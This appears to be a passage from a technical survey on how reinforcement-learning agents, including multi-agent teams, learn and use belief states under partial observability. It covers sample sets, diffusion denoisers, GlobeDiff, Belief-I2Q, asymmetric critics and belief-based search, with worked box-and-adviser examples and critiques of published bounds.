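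### Beliefs that emerge from reward

A network trained on reward alone has no separate prediction target, yet Lambrechts and colleagues found that the memories of such networks carry information about the exact belief. They trained five recurrent designs to estimate the value of each action, using the maze and a simulated mountain hike with continuous positions. For the hike, they had to approximate the exact belief with a large set of sampled states. A separate network then estimated the mutual information between memory and belief, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Lambrechts and colleagues also describe a related 2020 result by Mikulik and colleagues, who found that the memories of trained agents closely matched the statistics an optimal agent would keep.

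Mutual information measures whether the memory retains enough to compute the belief, not whether the network has computed it. A memory that stored the whole history would get the highest possible score, because the belief is a function of the history. The fall in information about irrelevant variables during training is better evidence that these networks select what they keep, since a stored copy of the history would have retained that information.

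Some methods add a modest prediction target to a network that otherwise learns from reward. *SkyNet* (2026) adds outputs that predict the outcome of the game to MuZero, a system that plans with a learned model of a game. These outputs shape the network's memory without an explicit belief or any change to the planning. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) finds that a simple belief output already helped a recurrent architecture when conditions changed, but concludes that harder benchmarks are still needed to show the value of training on privileged beliefs, a more ambitious target.

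Gupta and colleagues isolated the effect of the training target by giving every agent the same estimate of the belief, a weighted set of sampled states, and varying only the network that compressed this set for the policy. Some networks learned from reward alone, while others first learned to reconstruct the whole belief or to predict one fact relevant to the task. Across eight tasks, networks that reconstructed the belief well didn't necessarily give the policy good input. Predicting a relevant fact brought large gains when it captured what the decision depended on, but it could do harm when the agent had to gather information. For example, a network trained only to predict the most likely box may discard what the agent needs to decide whether to ask again.

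## Representing several possible states at once

One history can fit several different states, and their average may be a state that cannot occur. Suppose the three boxes stand in corners of a room ten metres square, at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the agent has heard no advice. The reward's average position is (3.3, 3.3), where there is no box. Researchers call a belief multimodal when its probability is concentrated in several separate places. How much of that structure reaches the policy depends on how the belief model represents it.

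### Point estimates, bell curves, samples and generators

The simplest representation is a point estimate, which is a single state. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of three boxes. A network trained with squared error outputs the average of the three positions, which is a spot on the bare floor. A network that outputs the most likely state picks one of the boxes, but its output doesn't show that the other two are just as likely.

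An average gives the exact belief if the state is a one-hot vector. With a 1 for the right box and a 0 for the others, the average is $(\frac13, \frac13, \frac13)$, which is the probability of each box. But a one-hot vector needs an entry for every complete state. If the vector instead lists a state's features, averaging gives only the probability of each feature separately. The two lamps from earlier average one half each, whether they always match or always differ.

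A variance, or a covariance matrix in several dimensions, adds a measure of uncertainty to the mean. For the three boxes, the mean and covariance describe a bell curve centred on the bare floor at (3.3, 3.3), and its density at each box is only 37 per cent of its density at the centre. The policy's input then indicates that the reward's location is uncertain, but not that only three places are possible.

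*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* uses a form like this. In its test, the agent receives observations of a hidden label, −1 or +1, with noise of unknown strength. It can guess the label or wait for another observation at a penalty of 0.05. The policy receives a running mean and a running measure of uncertainty. Its average return was 0.919, compared with 0.924 for a policy using an ordinary recurrent summary. When the noise was stronger than in training, the returns were 0.650 and 0.643 respectively. Both differences are smaller than the spread over three training runs. The task also suits this form unusually well, because with Gaussian noise, the number of observations, their mean and their variance contain all the information the observations provide about the label.

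Gupta and colleagues tested a harder case, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find a target in an arena with four dens along a diagonal. In each episode, the target can be in either of two dens, one near the centre and one far from it on the opposite side. It is in the near den with probability 0.74, which puts its average position exactly at the centre. The other two dens are the mirror image of this pair and would give the same mean and covariance, but entering either of them ends the episode in failure. A policy that received only the mean and covariance succeeded 29 per cent of the time, while policies that read a whole set of samples succeeded 73 to 75 per cent.

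Higher moments, which describe features such as lopsidedness, were nearly as good here, at 72 per cent. But in a related task with a moving target they reached only 18 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the mean and covariance and 69 to 87 per cent for networks that take the samples as input.

A large enough set of samples can represent a belief of any shape. After one answer from the unreliable adviser, each wrong box has probability $\frac16$, so ten samples miss a given wrong box 16 per cent of the time. A hundred samples almost never miss it, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of uncertain features. *ESCORT* (Zhang, 2025) moves the samples in a way that preserves dependencies between features, to make better use of each one.

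The policy also has to extract useful information from the set of samples. Samples have no natural order, so Gupta and colleagues used networks whose output doesn't depend on order, for example by processing every sample with the same small network and adding up the results. Even these networks may not learn to use the samples from reward alone. In one of their rescue tasks, the agent has to reach whichever of five survivors transmits least often. No policy trained only on reward exceeded a 21 per cent success rate, about the same as picking a survivor at random. The best network reached 88 per cent after first learning to predict where the right survivor was.

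A diffusion model generates samples on demand. To train one, engineers add random noise to true states and teach a network, the denoiser, to remove it using the history. To draw a sample, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. In *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments*, Quilter, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to draw several possible maps of an agent's unseen surroundings, then plan a short route that works well across them.

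| Form | Output for three equally likely boxes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| average position | (3.3, 3.3) | no box is there |
| most likely state | one corner | hides the other two |
| mean and covariance | a bell curve around (3.3, 3.3) | highest density where no box is |
| set of samples | about a third of the samples at each corner | can miss unlikely states |
| diffusion model | one corner per run, each a third of the time | many steps per sample, and probabilities only from repeated runs |

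### Possible states as fixed points

It may seem odd that a denoiser can represent three separate boxes, since engineers train it with squared error, which favours averages. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On Diffusion Models for Multi-Agent Partial Observability*, explain how it does so. Their denoiser $f(h_i, y)$ reads agent $i$'s history and a noisy state $y$, which is the true state plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The best possible output is

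$$f^*(h_i, y) = \sum_s w_s(y)\, s, \qquad w_s(y) \propto \Pr(s \mid h_i)\, e^{-\lVert y - s \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

This is still an average, but states close to $y$ dominate it. If $\sigma$ is two metres and $y$ is the point (4, 3), the box at (0, 0) gets 92 per cent of the weight and the output is (0.75, 0.06). Feeding that point back into the denoiser gives a point within a millimetre of the box, and further steps leave it there.

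A fixed point is a point that the denoiser leaves unchanged, and it is stable if the denoiser also pulls nearby points towards it. Wang, Dong and colleagues prove that when the denoiser is perfect and the noise is small, the stable fixed points are the states consistent with the history.

The fixed points show which states are possible, but not how likely each one is. After ten answers from the unreliable adviser, all three boxes are still possible, so a perfect denoiser has three fixed points. The model can represent probabilities only through how often it ends at each point, which depends on where it starts. If the noise is small and the starting points are spread evenly over the room, 25 per cent of them end at (0, 0) and 37.5 per cent at each of the other two boxes, even though the boxes are equally likely.

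Wang, Dong and colleagues prove that the frequencies are nearly correct if the starting points follow a suitable distribution. Their proof obtains these starting points by drawing possible states in the proportions of the exact belief and adding noise, but an agent that could do this would already have the belief. Standard diffusion sampling avoids this problem by starting from very strong noise and reducing it in many small steps.

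### Four sensors and one target

The clearest example in the paper has four sensors in a square and one target, which is in one of four areas. Each sensor covers two areas and reports whether the target is in either, and two sensors cover each area. The target is in area 1. Sensors 1 and 2 detect it, so their denoisers have a single fixed point. Sensor 3 detects nothing, which leaves areas 1 and 4 possible, and its denoiser has a fixed point for each. The process ends at each equally often, matching the exact belief. Sensor 4 also has two possible areas, but area 1 is the only fixed point that all four sensors share.

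The original environment is collectively observable, meaning that the agents' joint observations determine the state. A second version is not, because its sensors miss a target in area 1 or 2 half the time. They never miss one in area 3 or 4, so a lack of detections rules out those areas but not areas 1 and 2. All four denoisers then share two fixed points. Better networks could not remove either one, because even a controller that reads every sensor could not resolve the uncertainty.

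Wang, Dong and colleagues state both results as general theorems. If the environment is collectively observable, perfect denoisers share exactly one fixed point, the true state. Otherwise, every state that the joint history allows is a shared fixed point. The proof of the first theorem is by contradiction. If two states were fixed points for every agent, each agent would observe the same thing in both, which would violate collective observability.

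That reasoning works when the state determines each agent's observation, as in the first version of the sensor example, but it can fail when observations are random. Suppose a hidden switch is on or off. Agent A sees a random bit, and agent B sees the same bit if the switch is on and the opposite bit if it is off. The two bits together determine the switch's state, but neither alone gives any information about it, so both agents' denoisers have fixed points at "on" and "off". The agents therefore share two fixed points even though the environment is collectively observable. They could identify the state by exchanging their bits, but not by exchanging lists of possible states.

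### When the denoiser is imperfect

In a larger test, with 25 sensors and two targets, the fixed points no longer coincided with real states. Each agent's denoiser had slightly different fixed points, so the agents might have none in common. Wang, Dong and colleagues reduced this estimation error with wider networks and more training data.

They measure the error by starting the process at the true state $s$ and recording how far away it settles. Let $D(h_i, s)$ be that distance. Near a fixed point, a denoiser behaves roughly like a linear function of the history, so they compare it with the best linear prediction of states from histories in a set of training examples. Their bound is

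$$D(h_i, s) < \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_s) - \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_{sh} \Sigma_h^{-1} \Sigma_{hs}),$$

where $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_h$ are the covariance matrices of the states and histories, and $\Sigma_{sh}$ and $\Sigma_{hs}$ contain the covariances between them. The first term is the total variance of the states, and the second is the part that a linear model can predict.

The right-hand side is safer to treat as an estimate than as a guarantee. The proof assumes that training makes the denoiser more accurate than the linear model, which training doesn't ensure. It also uses an average squared error to bound a single distance. In the experiments, the estimate was above the measured deviations, and it was close to them when the researchers calculated it from sufficiently similar examples.

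The estimate also mixes irreducible uncertainty with the network's error, which the bound is meant to measure. If the agent has heard no advice and the boxes are one-hot vectors, no linear model can predict anything and the right-hand side is $\frac23$, even though a perfect denoiser has a deviation of zero. The $\frac23$ is entirely irreducible uncertainty.

### Composite diffusion

When no two agents have quite the same fixed points, they can't find the true state by comparing lists. Wang, Dong and colleagues instead pass one noisy state from agent to agent. Each applies its own denoiser once:

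$$y \leftarrow f(h_1, f(h_2, \dots f(h_n, y))).$$

They call this composite diffusion. In the four-sensor example, sensor 3 alone might move the noisy state to area 4. Sensors 1 and 2 move it towards area 1, which is also consistent with sensor 3, and it can settle there.

The procedure then checks that the last few points are stable and that each agent's denoiser, run repeatedly from the final point, does not move it far. If either check fails, the agents discard the result and start again from new noise. In collectively observable environments, the researchers prove that a result that passes both checks is no further from the true state than the largest deviation of any agent's fixed point. The proof requires these deviations to be less than a sixth of the distance between the two closest states. It also relies on the earlier theorem, so the switch is an exception here too. If only some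 of the agents take part, the process can settle on a wrong state that fits their histories.

The main test used SMACv2, a benchmark of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II with random starting positions and unit types. Wang, Dong and colleagues report accuracy as a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, on which ten more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. Except where the table says otherwise, the networks learned from 100,000 examples with histories of five observations:

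| Setting | Training data: individual | Training data: composite | Test data: individual | Test data: composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 observation | 26.39 | 27.88 | 20.77 | 23.54 |
| 5 observations | 28.20 | 30.77 | 17.43 | 20.40 |
| 10 observations | 31.86 | 33.13 | 16.54 | 18.94 |
| 5 observations, 500,000 examples | 35.29 | 36.39 | 23.22 | 25.49 |

On the test data, composite diffusion reduced the squared error by 40 to 50 per cent. It also had more information, since it used every agent's history while each individual model used only one agent's.

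On new data, an individual model's squared error was more than two and a half times as large with a history of ten observations as with a history of one. A longer history cannot increase the irreducible uncertainty on average, so the increase must be estimation error. Longer histories helped on the training data, which supports this explanation. The networks were fitting details of that data that didn't carry over to new battles.

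Composite diffusion isn't compatible with decentralised execution because the agents must communicate in a chain. At every denoising step, each agent receives the previous agent's output, a vector as large as the whole state, and sends its own output to the next. The final check also requires every agent's denoiser. Agents with such a channel could often send their observations instead, and avoid the problem with the switch.

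In individual diffusion, each agent draws a state from its own denoiser without exchanging messages, so agents may act on different states. In a small further experiment on one SMACv2 map, each agent gave its sampled state to a policy trained with MAPPO, a standard learning algorithm for teams. The team learned faster than with ordinary MAPPO but did slightly worse than with the true state.

In *Beyond Local Views*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2024) had already built a method on this principle. Each agent reconstructs the whole state from its own history, and a second network extracts what is relevant to the agent's decision. To save time, they use the true state during training and the generated state only when the team is tested or deployed. In the 2026 version, Xu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that partial views are enough to recover the overall structure. When partial views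 are not enough, the policy receives one plausible state with no indication that others were possible.

### GlobeDiff

*GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a diffusion model with the latent variable of the conditional autoencoder described earlier. The model takes an input $x$ and uses the latent variable $z$ to select among the states that fit $x$.

In Wang and Li's autoencoder, $z$ comes from a fixed distribution and the decoder produces a single bell curve. In GlobeDiff, a prior network $p_\phi(z \mid x)$ computes the distribution of $z$ from the input, and a diffusion model replaces the decoder. In the box example, each region of $z$ could stand for one box. The prior network should then give box 1's region a probability of $\frac23$ after an answer for box 1.

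In training, a posterior network $q_\psi(z \mid x, s)$ serves as the encoder, proposing $z$ from the true state and the input. The algorithm adds noise $\epsilon$ to the state, and the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ has to predict that noise from the noisy state, the input and $z$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(s^k, x, z, k) \rVert^2\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\psi(z \mid x, s) \,\|\, p_\phi(z \mid x)\big),$$

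where $s^k$ is the state after $k$ steps of added noise and $\beta$ sets the balance. The second term trains the prior network to anticipate the posterior network's choices without seeing the state.

During use, the agent draws $z$ from the prior network. It then starts from random noise, runs five denoising steps, and gives the result to its policy as if it were the true state. Yang and colleagues first train the model on recorded games, then update it every 50 episodes as the team's behaviour changes. As in Xu's method, the policy learns from true states.

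They tested GlobeDiff on modified versions of SMAC-v1 and SMAC-v2, marked "PO" for partial observability. They removed enemies' types and health from the observations because narrowing the agents' view in the original game had hardly affected play. In SMAC-v1 (PO), each agent used its own last few observations as the input $x$. In SMAC-v2 (PO), the agents communicated, and $x$ contained all their current observations.

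| Benchmark and input | Map | MAPPO win rate | GlobeDiff win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC-v1 (PO), own observations | MMM2 | 27% | 49% |
| | 3s5z vs 3s6z | 20% | 28% |
| | 6h vs 8z | 12% | 47% |
| SMAC-v2 (PO), joint observations | Zerg, 5 v 5 | 22% | 33% |
| | Protoss, 5 v 5 | 21% | 38% |
| | Terran, 5 v 5 | 16% | 24% |
| | Zerg, 10 v 10 | 13% | 25% |
| | Zerg, 10 v 11 | 6% | 12% |
| | Terran, 10 v 11 | 2% | 7% |

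Only the first three rows are evidence about decentralised execution, because in the other six GlobeDiff's agents received their teammates' observations and ordinary MAPPO's didn't. Those extra observations alone don't seem to explain the gain, though. When Yang and colleagues gave the joint observations directly to MAPPO's policy, it did worse on some maps than without them.

GlobeDiff did not significantly outperform MAPPO on most maps when its diffusion model was replaced with an ordinary network that outputs one state, or with a conditional autoencoder. Enlarging MAPPO's networks to match GlobeDiff's total size of roughly 13 million parameters raised the win rate by one to three points on the SMAC-v2 maps, but lowered it from 27 to 1 per cent on MMM2. The drop suggests that the larger network didn't train properly, so the MMM2 result is a poor test of whether size could explain the gains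 there. Each result comes from three training runs.

### Why squared error is a poor test of a belief

Yang and colleagues also bound GlobeDiff's error. Let $\hat s$ be a generated state and $s$ the true one. Their first theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat s - s \rVert^2 \le 2 W_2^2 + 4 \operatorname{Var}(s \mid x).$$

The 2-Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far probability would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the exact one, and is zero for a perfect model. The conditional variance $\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x)$ is the average squared distance of the true state from its mean $\mu$, given the input. It doesn't depend on the model, so the second term remains even after perfect training. As with the logarithmic loss, a large total can result from either estimation error or irreducible uncertainty.

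The printed proof mistakenly applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, treating $(a + b)^2$ as at most $a^2 + b^2$. The correct upper bound is $2a^2 + 2b^2$, and with it the same argument gives only $4W_2^2 + 6\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x)$.

A more direct argument rescues the theorem. Given the input, the model draws $\hat s$ without seeing $s$, so the two are independent. The cross term in the expanded square then averages to zero, and

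$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat s - s \rVert^2 &= \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat s - \mu \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Var}(s \mid x) \\
&\le \big(W_2 + \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x)}\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(s \mid x) \\
&\le 2W_2^2 + 3\operatorname{Var}(s \mid x).
\end{aligned}
$$

This is slightly stronger than the stated bound.

The first line implies that a perfect model's average squared error is exactly twice the conditional variance. A model that always outputs the mean has half that error. For example, if three equally likely boxes are represented as one-hot vectors, a perfect model samples the wrong box two times in three, at a squared distance of 2, so its average squared error is $\frac43$. The mean, $(\frac13, \frac13, \frac13)$, is always at a squared distance of $\frac23$. A model that always generates box 1 also has an average squared error of $\frac43$, even though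 it never generates the other two boxes.

A better test also rewards variety among the samples when the truth is uncertain. The energy score does this by subtracting half the average distance between two independent samples, $\hat s$ and $\hat s'$, from the average distance to the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat s - s \rVert - \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat s - \hat s' \rVert.$$

Lower is better for both measures:

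| Model's output for three equally likely boxes | Squared error | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| each box a third of the time | 1.33 | 0.47 |
| always box 1 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| always the average | 0.67 | 0.82 |

GlobeDiff's second theorem deals with multimodal beliefs. It assumes that the exact belief is a mixture of well-separated bell curves, and bounds the distance from a generated state to the centre of one of them. The generated state is then close to a possible state, but not necessarily the true one, and the same would hold for a model that always produced box 1. Yang and colleagues offer two-dimensional plots, in which true and generated states form similar clusters, as evidence that GlobeDiff keeps the different possibilities. The plots can reveal a missing cluster, but they don't show whether the model is calibrated.

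The decibel figures for SMACv2 are also based on squared error. Replacing a perfect sampler's samples with the mean of the same belief would halve that error and add three decibels, about as much as composite diffusion gained, without any new information about the battle.

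## Using a belief to choose actions

A learned belief affects an agent's actions only through some rule for choosing them. The simplest rule is a policy network that receives the belief as an extra input. A belief can also help estimate how good an action is, either during training or when the agent chooses, and it can help agents decide what to tell their teammates.

### Samples as input to a policy

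Believer and Belief-I2Q both give the policy the latest observation and a belief, and both obtain the belief by drawing samples $\hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_n$ from an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues pass each of Believer's samples through a small network, average the results, and pass the average through another network:

$$W(b) = W_{\mathrm{agg}}\Big(\frac1n \sum_j W_{\mathrm{enc}}(\hat s_j)\Big).$$

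Paul Pritz and Kin Leung introduced Belief-I2Q in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. It averages the samples themselves to form the belief, $b(h_i) = \frac1n \sum_j \hat s_j$.

This can lose information about the belief. Suppose the boxes are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10). If $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ turns each sampled position into a one-hot vector for the nearest box, Believer's average is the share of samples at each box, which estimates the belief. Belief-I2Q's average is a position, such as (3.3, 3.3). A policy that has learned where the three boxes are could still recover the probabilities from this position, because every mixture of three corners has a different average. A fourth box at (10, 10) would make that impossible, because (5, 5) could mean that the reward is equally likely to be in either of two opposite corners, in either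 of the other two, or in any of the four. One of Pritz and Leung's tests has treasures in exactly three corners of a grid, so it can't reveal this weakness.

Averaging also distorts the uncertainty. For each value of the latent variable $z$, the decoder outputs a mean and a variance, and Belief-I2Q averages both. But the total variance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_z[\operatorname{Var}(s \mid z)] + \operatorname{Var}_z(\mathbb{E}[s \mid z]).$$

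The average of the decoder's variances is only the first part. If the decoder used each region of $z$ for one box, that part would be close to zero, and the policy would receive a position on the bare floor with almost no uncertainty. In Pritz and Leung's plots, the average lies near the midpoint of the treasures before anyone has asked for advice, and the decoder's own variance is large. This suggests their decoder spread one wide bell curve over all three treasures instead of using $z$ to separate them. Once the advice arrives, the samples agree and averaging loses very little information.

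### Learning action values with Belief-I2Q

Belief-I2Q learns an action value $Q_i(\cdot, a_i)$ for each agent, which estimates the total reward after action $a_i$. The agent takes the action with the highest value, so there is no separate policy network. These values are difficult to learn when teammates are learning too, because an agent's stored experience was collected while its teammates followed older policies (*Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

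Suppose two robots stand at a closed door. If both push, it opens, and on the next step they collect a treasure worth 1. If only one pushes, the door jams and they lose 1. If neither pushes, nothing happens. An untrained partner pushes one time in ten, so pushing is worth −0.8 on average and waiting −0.1, and both robots learn to wait.

I2Q, the 2022 method that Belief-I2Q extends, avoids this by having each agent learn as if its teammates always made the best reply to its action. Formally, it uses the ideal transition probabilities

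$$P_i^*(s' \mid s, a_i) = P\big(s' \mid s, a_i, \pi_{-i}^*(s, a_i)\big),$$

where $\pi_{-i}^*$ is the teammates' best reply. The agent doesn't know that reply, so it first learns the value of moving from one state to another:

$$Q_i^{ss}(s, s') = r + \gamma \max_{s''} Q_i^{ss}(s', s''),$$

where the maximum covers the states reachable from $s'$. These values don't depend on which actions caused the move, so experience with a bad partner remains useful. The robots need to see the door open only occasionally to learn that moving from "closed" to "open" is worth 1, ignoring the discount. A second function, $f_i(s, a_i)$, predicts the best state that an action could lead to. For pushing, that is the open door, so pushing is worth 1 and both robots push.

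Belief-I2Q starts with the pre-training described earlier, in which the agents act at random and the simulator labels each history with the true state. The labels then disappear. Each agent stores only its own observations and actions and the team's reward, and learns from those. Write $g_i = (o_i, b(h_i))$ for its observation and belief together. Its state-to-state value becomes an observation-to-observation value, $Q_i^{ss}(o_i, o_i')$. Training minimises the squared difference between this value and the target

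$$y_i = r + \gamma\, \bar Q_i^{ss}(o_i', \hat o_i''), \qquad \hat o_i'' = f_i(g_i', a_i^*).$$

Here $a_i^*$ is the next action with the highest action value, and $\hat o_i''$ is the observation that $f_i$ predicts will follow it. The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the training target steady. The transition function maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\, Q_i^{ss}(o_i, f_i(g_i, a_i)) - \lVert f_i(g_i, a_i) - o_i' \rVert^2\Big].$$

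Its first term pulls the prediction towards valuable observations, and its second keeps the prediction close to observations that really followed the action. Finally, the action value minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_i(g_i, a_i) - r - \gamma \max_{a} \bar Q_i(\hat g_i', a)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\hat g_i'$ combines the observation predicted by $f_i$ with the belief after the agent adds that observation to its history.

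The belief therefore reaches $f_i$ and $Q_i$ but not $Q_i^{ss}$. If the adviser's answer is visible for only one step, $Q_i^{ss}$ afterwards receives the same input whether or not the agent has heard the answer, so the values that guide $f_i$ are averages over both cases.

### I2Q's assumptions when the state is hidden

I2Q's convergence result assumes that the environment is deterministic, that the agents share a reward, and that they all observe the same state. Pritz and Leung drop the last assumption and keep the other two. Hiding the state doesn't affect the shared reward but undermines determinism.

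Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors. The right one always leads to a treasure worth 0.8. In half of all episodes the left one leads to a treasure worth 1, and in the rest it leads to a dead end. The agent cannot tell which from its history. The environment is deterministic because the hidden state fixes what lies on the left, but to the agent, going left leads to one of two observations at random. Training pulls $f_i$ towards the more valuable observation, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$, so the estimated value of going left can rise from 0.5 towards 1. An agent that goes left as a result receives 0.3 less on average than if it had gone right.

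The same optimism helped the robots at the door because a partner can learn to push, but it doesn't help here because no teammate can learn to move the treasure. A perfect belief model wouldn't help either, because the exact belief is 50–50 in every episode and gives $f_i$ no information about the hidden state. If the history did reveal the hidden state, the next observation would be predictable and the assumption would hold again. Belief-I2Q is therefore well justified only when the decodability error is low.

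The assumption of a shared state matters because a teammate can't make the best reply to a state it doesn't know. In the rescuers' problem with a score of −20 for splitting up, the ideal teammate always joins the first rescuer. A rescuer who assumed such a teammate and whose signal pointed left would value the left door at 6 and the right door at −6. Both rescuers would then follow their own signals and average −0.4, although they could average 0 by agreeing on a door in advance.

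I2Q's convergence proof therefore doesn't carry over to Belief-I2Q. The survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes finding ideal transition probabilities in stochastic environments as an open problem, even when agents observe the state. Jiang and Lu, who also proposed I2Q, get around this problem in *Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) by having each agent look for the best transition probabilities that its teammates' policies could produce, instead of the best single next state. The left corridor is a 50–50 gamble under every policy, so its value stays at 0.5. The survey reports that the method converges in stochastic environments too, if agents can sample all the possible transition probabilities. But it still learns values for states, so it doesn't help the rescuers.

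### A critic that sees only the true state

In actor-critic methods, the critic's estimates $V$ tell the actor whether a step went better than expected. The measure is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

and training makes actions with higher errors more likely. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so engineers often give the critic the true state. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that a critic that receives nothing else can mislead the actor, because the state doesn't record what the agent has found out.

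In the box example, suppose the adviser always tells the truth and charges 0.2. The agent begins by asking with probability $p$ and otherwise opens a box at random. If it asks, it then always opens the box the adviser names. Without discounting, asking first is worth 0.8 and guessing is worth $\frac13$, so asking is better by $\frac7{15}$, or about 0.47.

Asking doesn't change where the reward is, so a critic that sees only the state gives the same value before and after the question. The error for asking is therefore −0.2, the penalty for asking. With this policy, the critic's value settles at $\frac13 + \frac7{15}p$, so the error for guessing averages $-\frac7{15}p$. Learning favours asking only if $p$ is more than $\frac37$, so an agent that asks less than 43 per cent of the time will learn to ask even less.

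Baisero and Amato prove that the value of a state is generally not well defined for an agent that acts on its history, so the problem is more than a bad estimate. The value depends on how likely the agent is to have heard the answer, which the state alone doesn't determine. The agent can't have heard it at the first step but may have later. The critic still produces numbers, but they depend on the mixture of histories in the latest training data.

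Even when $V(s)$ is well defined, it is generally biased, meaning that its average over the belief may not equal the value of the history, $V(h)$. The proof uses two histories that give the same belief but lead the policy to act differently. With the unreliable adviser, an agent that has heard nothing and one that has heard "1, 2, 3" both assign $\frac13$ to each box. If the policy asks in the first case and guesses in the second, the two histories have different values, but averaging $V(s)$ over the belief gives the same number for both.

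There is no bias if every observation identifies the state and the policy uses only the latest observation. These conditions nearly held in the robot experiments for which Pinto and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, because each image showed the whole workspace.

Baisero and Amato's remedy is to give the critic the history as well. The history determines what the agent will do, and the state determines how the environment will respond. The resulting values satisfy

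$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V(h, s)\big],$$

which is enough to make the policy gradient unbiased. In the box example, this critic values the situation at 1 after the answer and at $\frac13 + \frac7{15}p$ before it, so asking comes out ahead by 0.47 whatever $p$ is.

Baisero and Amato suggest that adding the state helps the critic, even though the history already determines $V(h)$, because the state is a hint about the belief, which the critic would otherwise have to infer from the history. They point out that, in theory, any state drawn from the exact belief would work as well as the true one.

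The comparison of critics covered eight navigation tasks, with 20 training runs for each method. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, the agent has to visit a priest to learn which branch of a fork leads to heaven. The agent learned to solve these tasks only when trained with the critic that used both history and state. Training with the state-only critic was competitive in one of the eight tasks. In the others, it failed, settled on a worse policy or became unstable.

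A critic that reads the history normally needs its own recurrent network. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) proves that the critic can use the actor's memory instead. The actor's choices depend on the history only through that memory, so the memory and the true state together determine the probabilities of everything that follows. The critic still needs the true state because the memory may omit facts about it that affect future rewards.

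In the test, a simulated drone chased another using a camera, with 20 training runs per critic. The new critic did at least as well as one with its own recurrent network and learned faster. The state-only critic matched the new critic in an open arena and was only slightly worse when a wall could hide the other drone. The bias therefore does not always reduce performance much, and its effect depends on how much the agent's history matters beyond the information in the state.

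Louette and colleagues note that their proof doesn't directly cover opponents that learn and have memories of their own. The same difficulty arises with teammates. If their actions depend on what they remember, the true state and one agent's memory no longer determine what will happen.

### Weighting the critic by a belief

The actor-critic of Cai and colleagues also gives the critic both the history and the state, which removes the bias. Its learned belief has a different purpose, which is to reduce the number of episodes that training needs. For every window $z$ of recent observations and actions, the algorithm updates the policy by

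$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid z) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid z)\, \exp\!\Big(\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat b(z)}\big[Q(z, s, a)\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat b(z)$ is the learned belief and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Opening box 1 is worth 1 if the reward is there and 0 if it isn't. After one answer from the unreliable adviser, an ordinary update uses whichever value applied in the recorded episode, while the belief-weighted update uses the average under the belief, $\frac23$. The belief-weighted algorithm can also improve the policy for windows that don't occur in the latest episodes, which the ordinary algorithm can't do. It therefore does more computation per episode but needs fewer episodes.

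If $H$ is the number of steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, the final policy falls short of the best policy with the same memory by at most a constant times

$$\epsilon + H^2 \epsilon_{\text{belief}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a chosen accuracy, and $\epsilon_{\text{belief}}$ is the largest average distance between the learned and exact beliefs at any step, under any such policy. The bound includes estimation error but has no term for irreducible uncertainty, because it compares the agent with a policy that faces the same uncertainty. Song and colleagues' bound for policy distillation does have such a term, because it compares the agent with a policy that sees the state.

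Because of the factor $H^2$, the guarantee is useful for long episodes only if the belief error is very small. In an episode of 100 steps, a belief error of 0.01 gives $H^2 \epsilon_{\text{belief}} = 100$, which is as large as the highest possible reward. Ignoring the constant, the belief error would have to be at most 0.0001 to keep that term within 1 per cent of the highest reward.

### Searching with sampled states

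An agent can also use a belief to plan at the moment of choice. Learned belief search, the method for Hanabi mentioned earlier, does this. Hu and colleagues published it in 2021. It starts from a blueprint, a policy trained in advance that all the players follow. On its turn, the searching player

1. samples possible hands for itself from the belief model, one card at a time;
2. simulates the rest of the game for each possible action and each sampled hand, with everyone following the blueprint;
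3. takes the action with the highest average final score.

Earlier search methods for Hanabi tracked the exact belief, which takes more computation as the number of possible hands grows. Using a learned belief, Hu and colleagues achieved 55 per cent of exact search's improvement with about one thirty-sixth of the computation, or 91 per cent with just over a fifth.

Because the simulated players follow policies that depend on histories, search can account for the value of gathering information, but only if the blueprint would use that information well. After one answer from the unreliable adviser, opening box 1 is worth 0.67. Asking for a second answer is worth about 0.70 if the blueprint asks again whenever two answers disagree, so search chooses to ask. If the blueprint always opens a leading box after two answers, asking is worth only 0.62, so search opens box 1.

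An overconfident belief can prevent search from asking any questions. With the network that assigns probability 0.95 to box 1, opening that box seems worth 0.95. Asking a question reduces the reward by 0.05, so no plan that begins with a question can seem better. Search therefore opens the box, whatever the blueprint would do.

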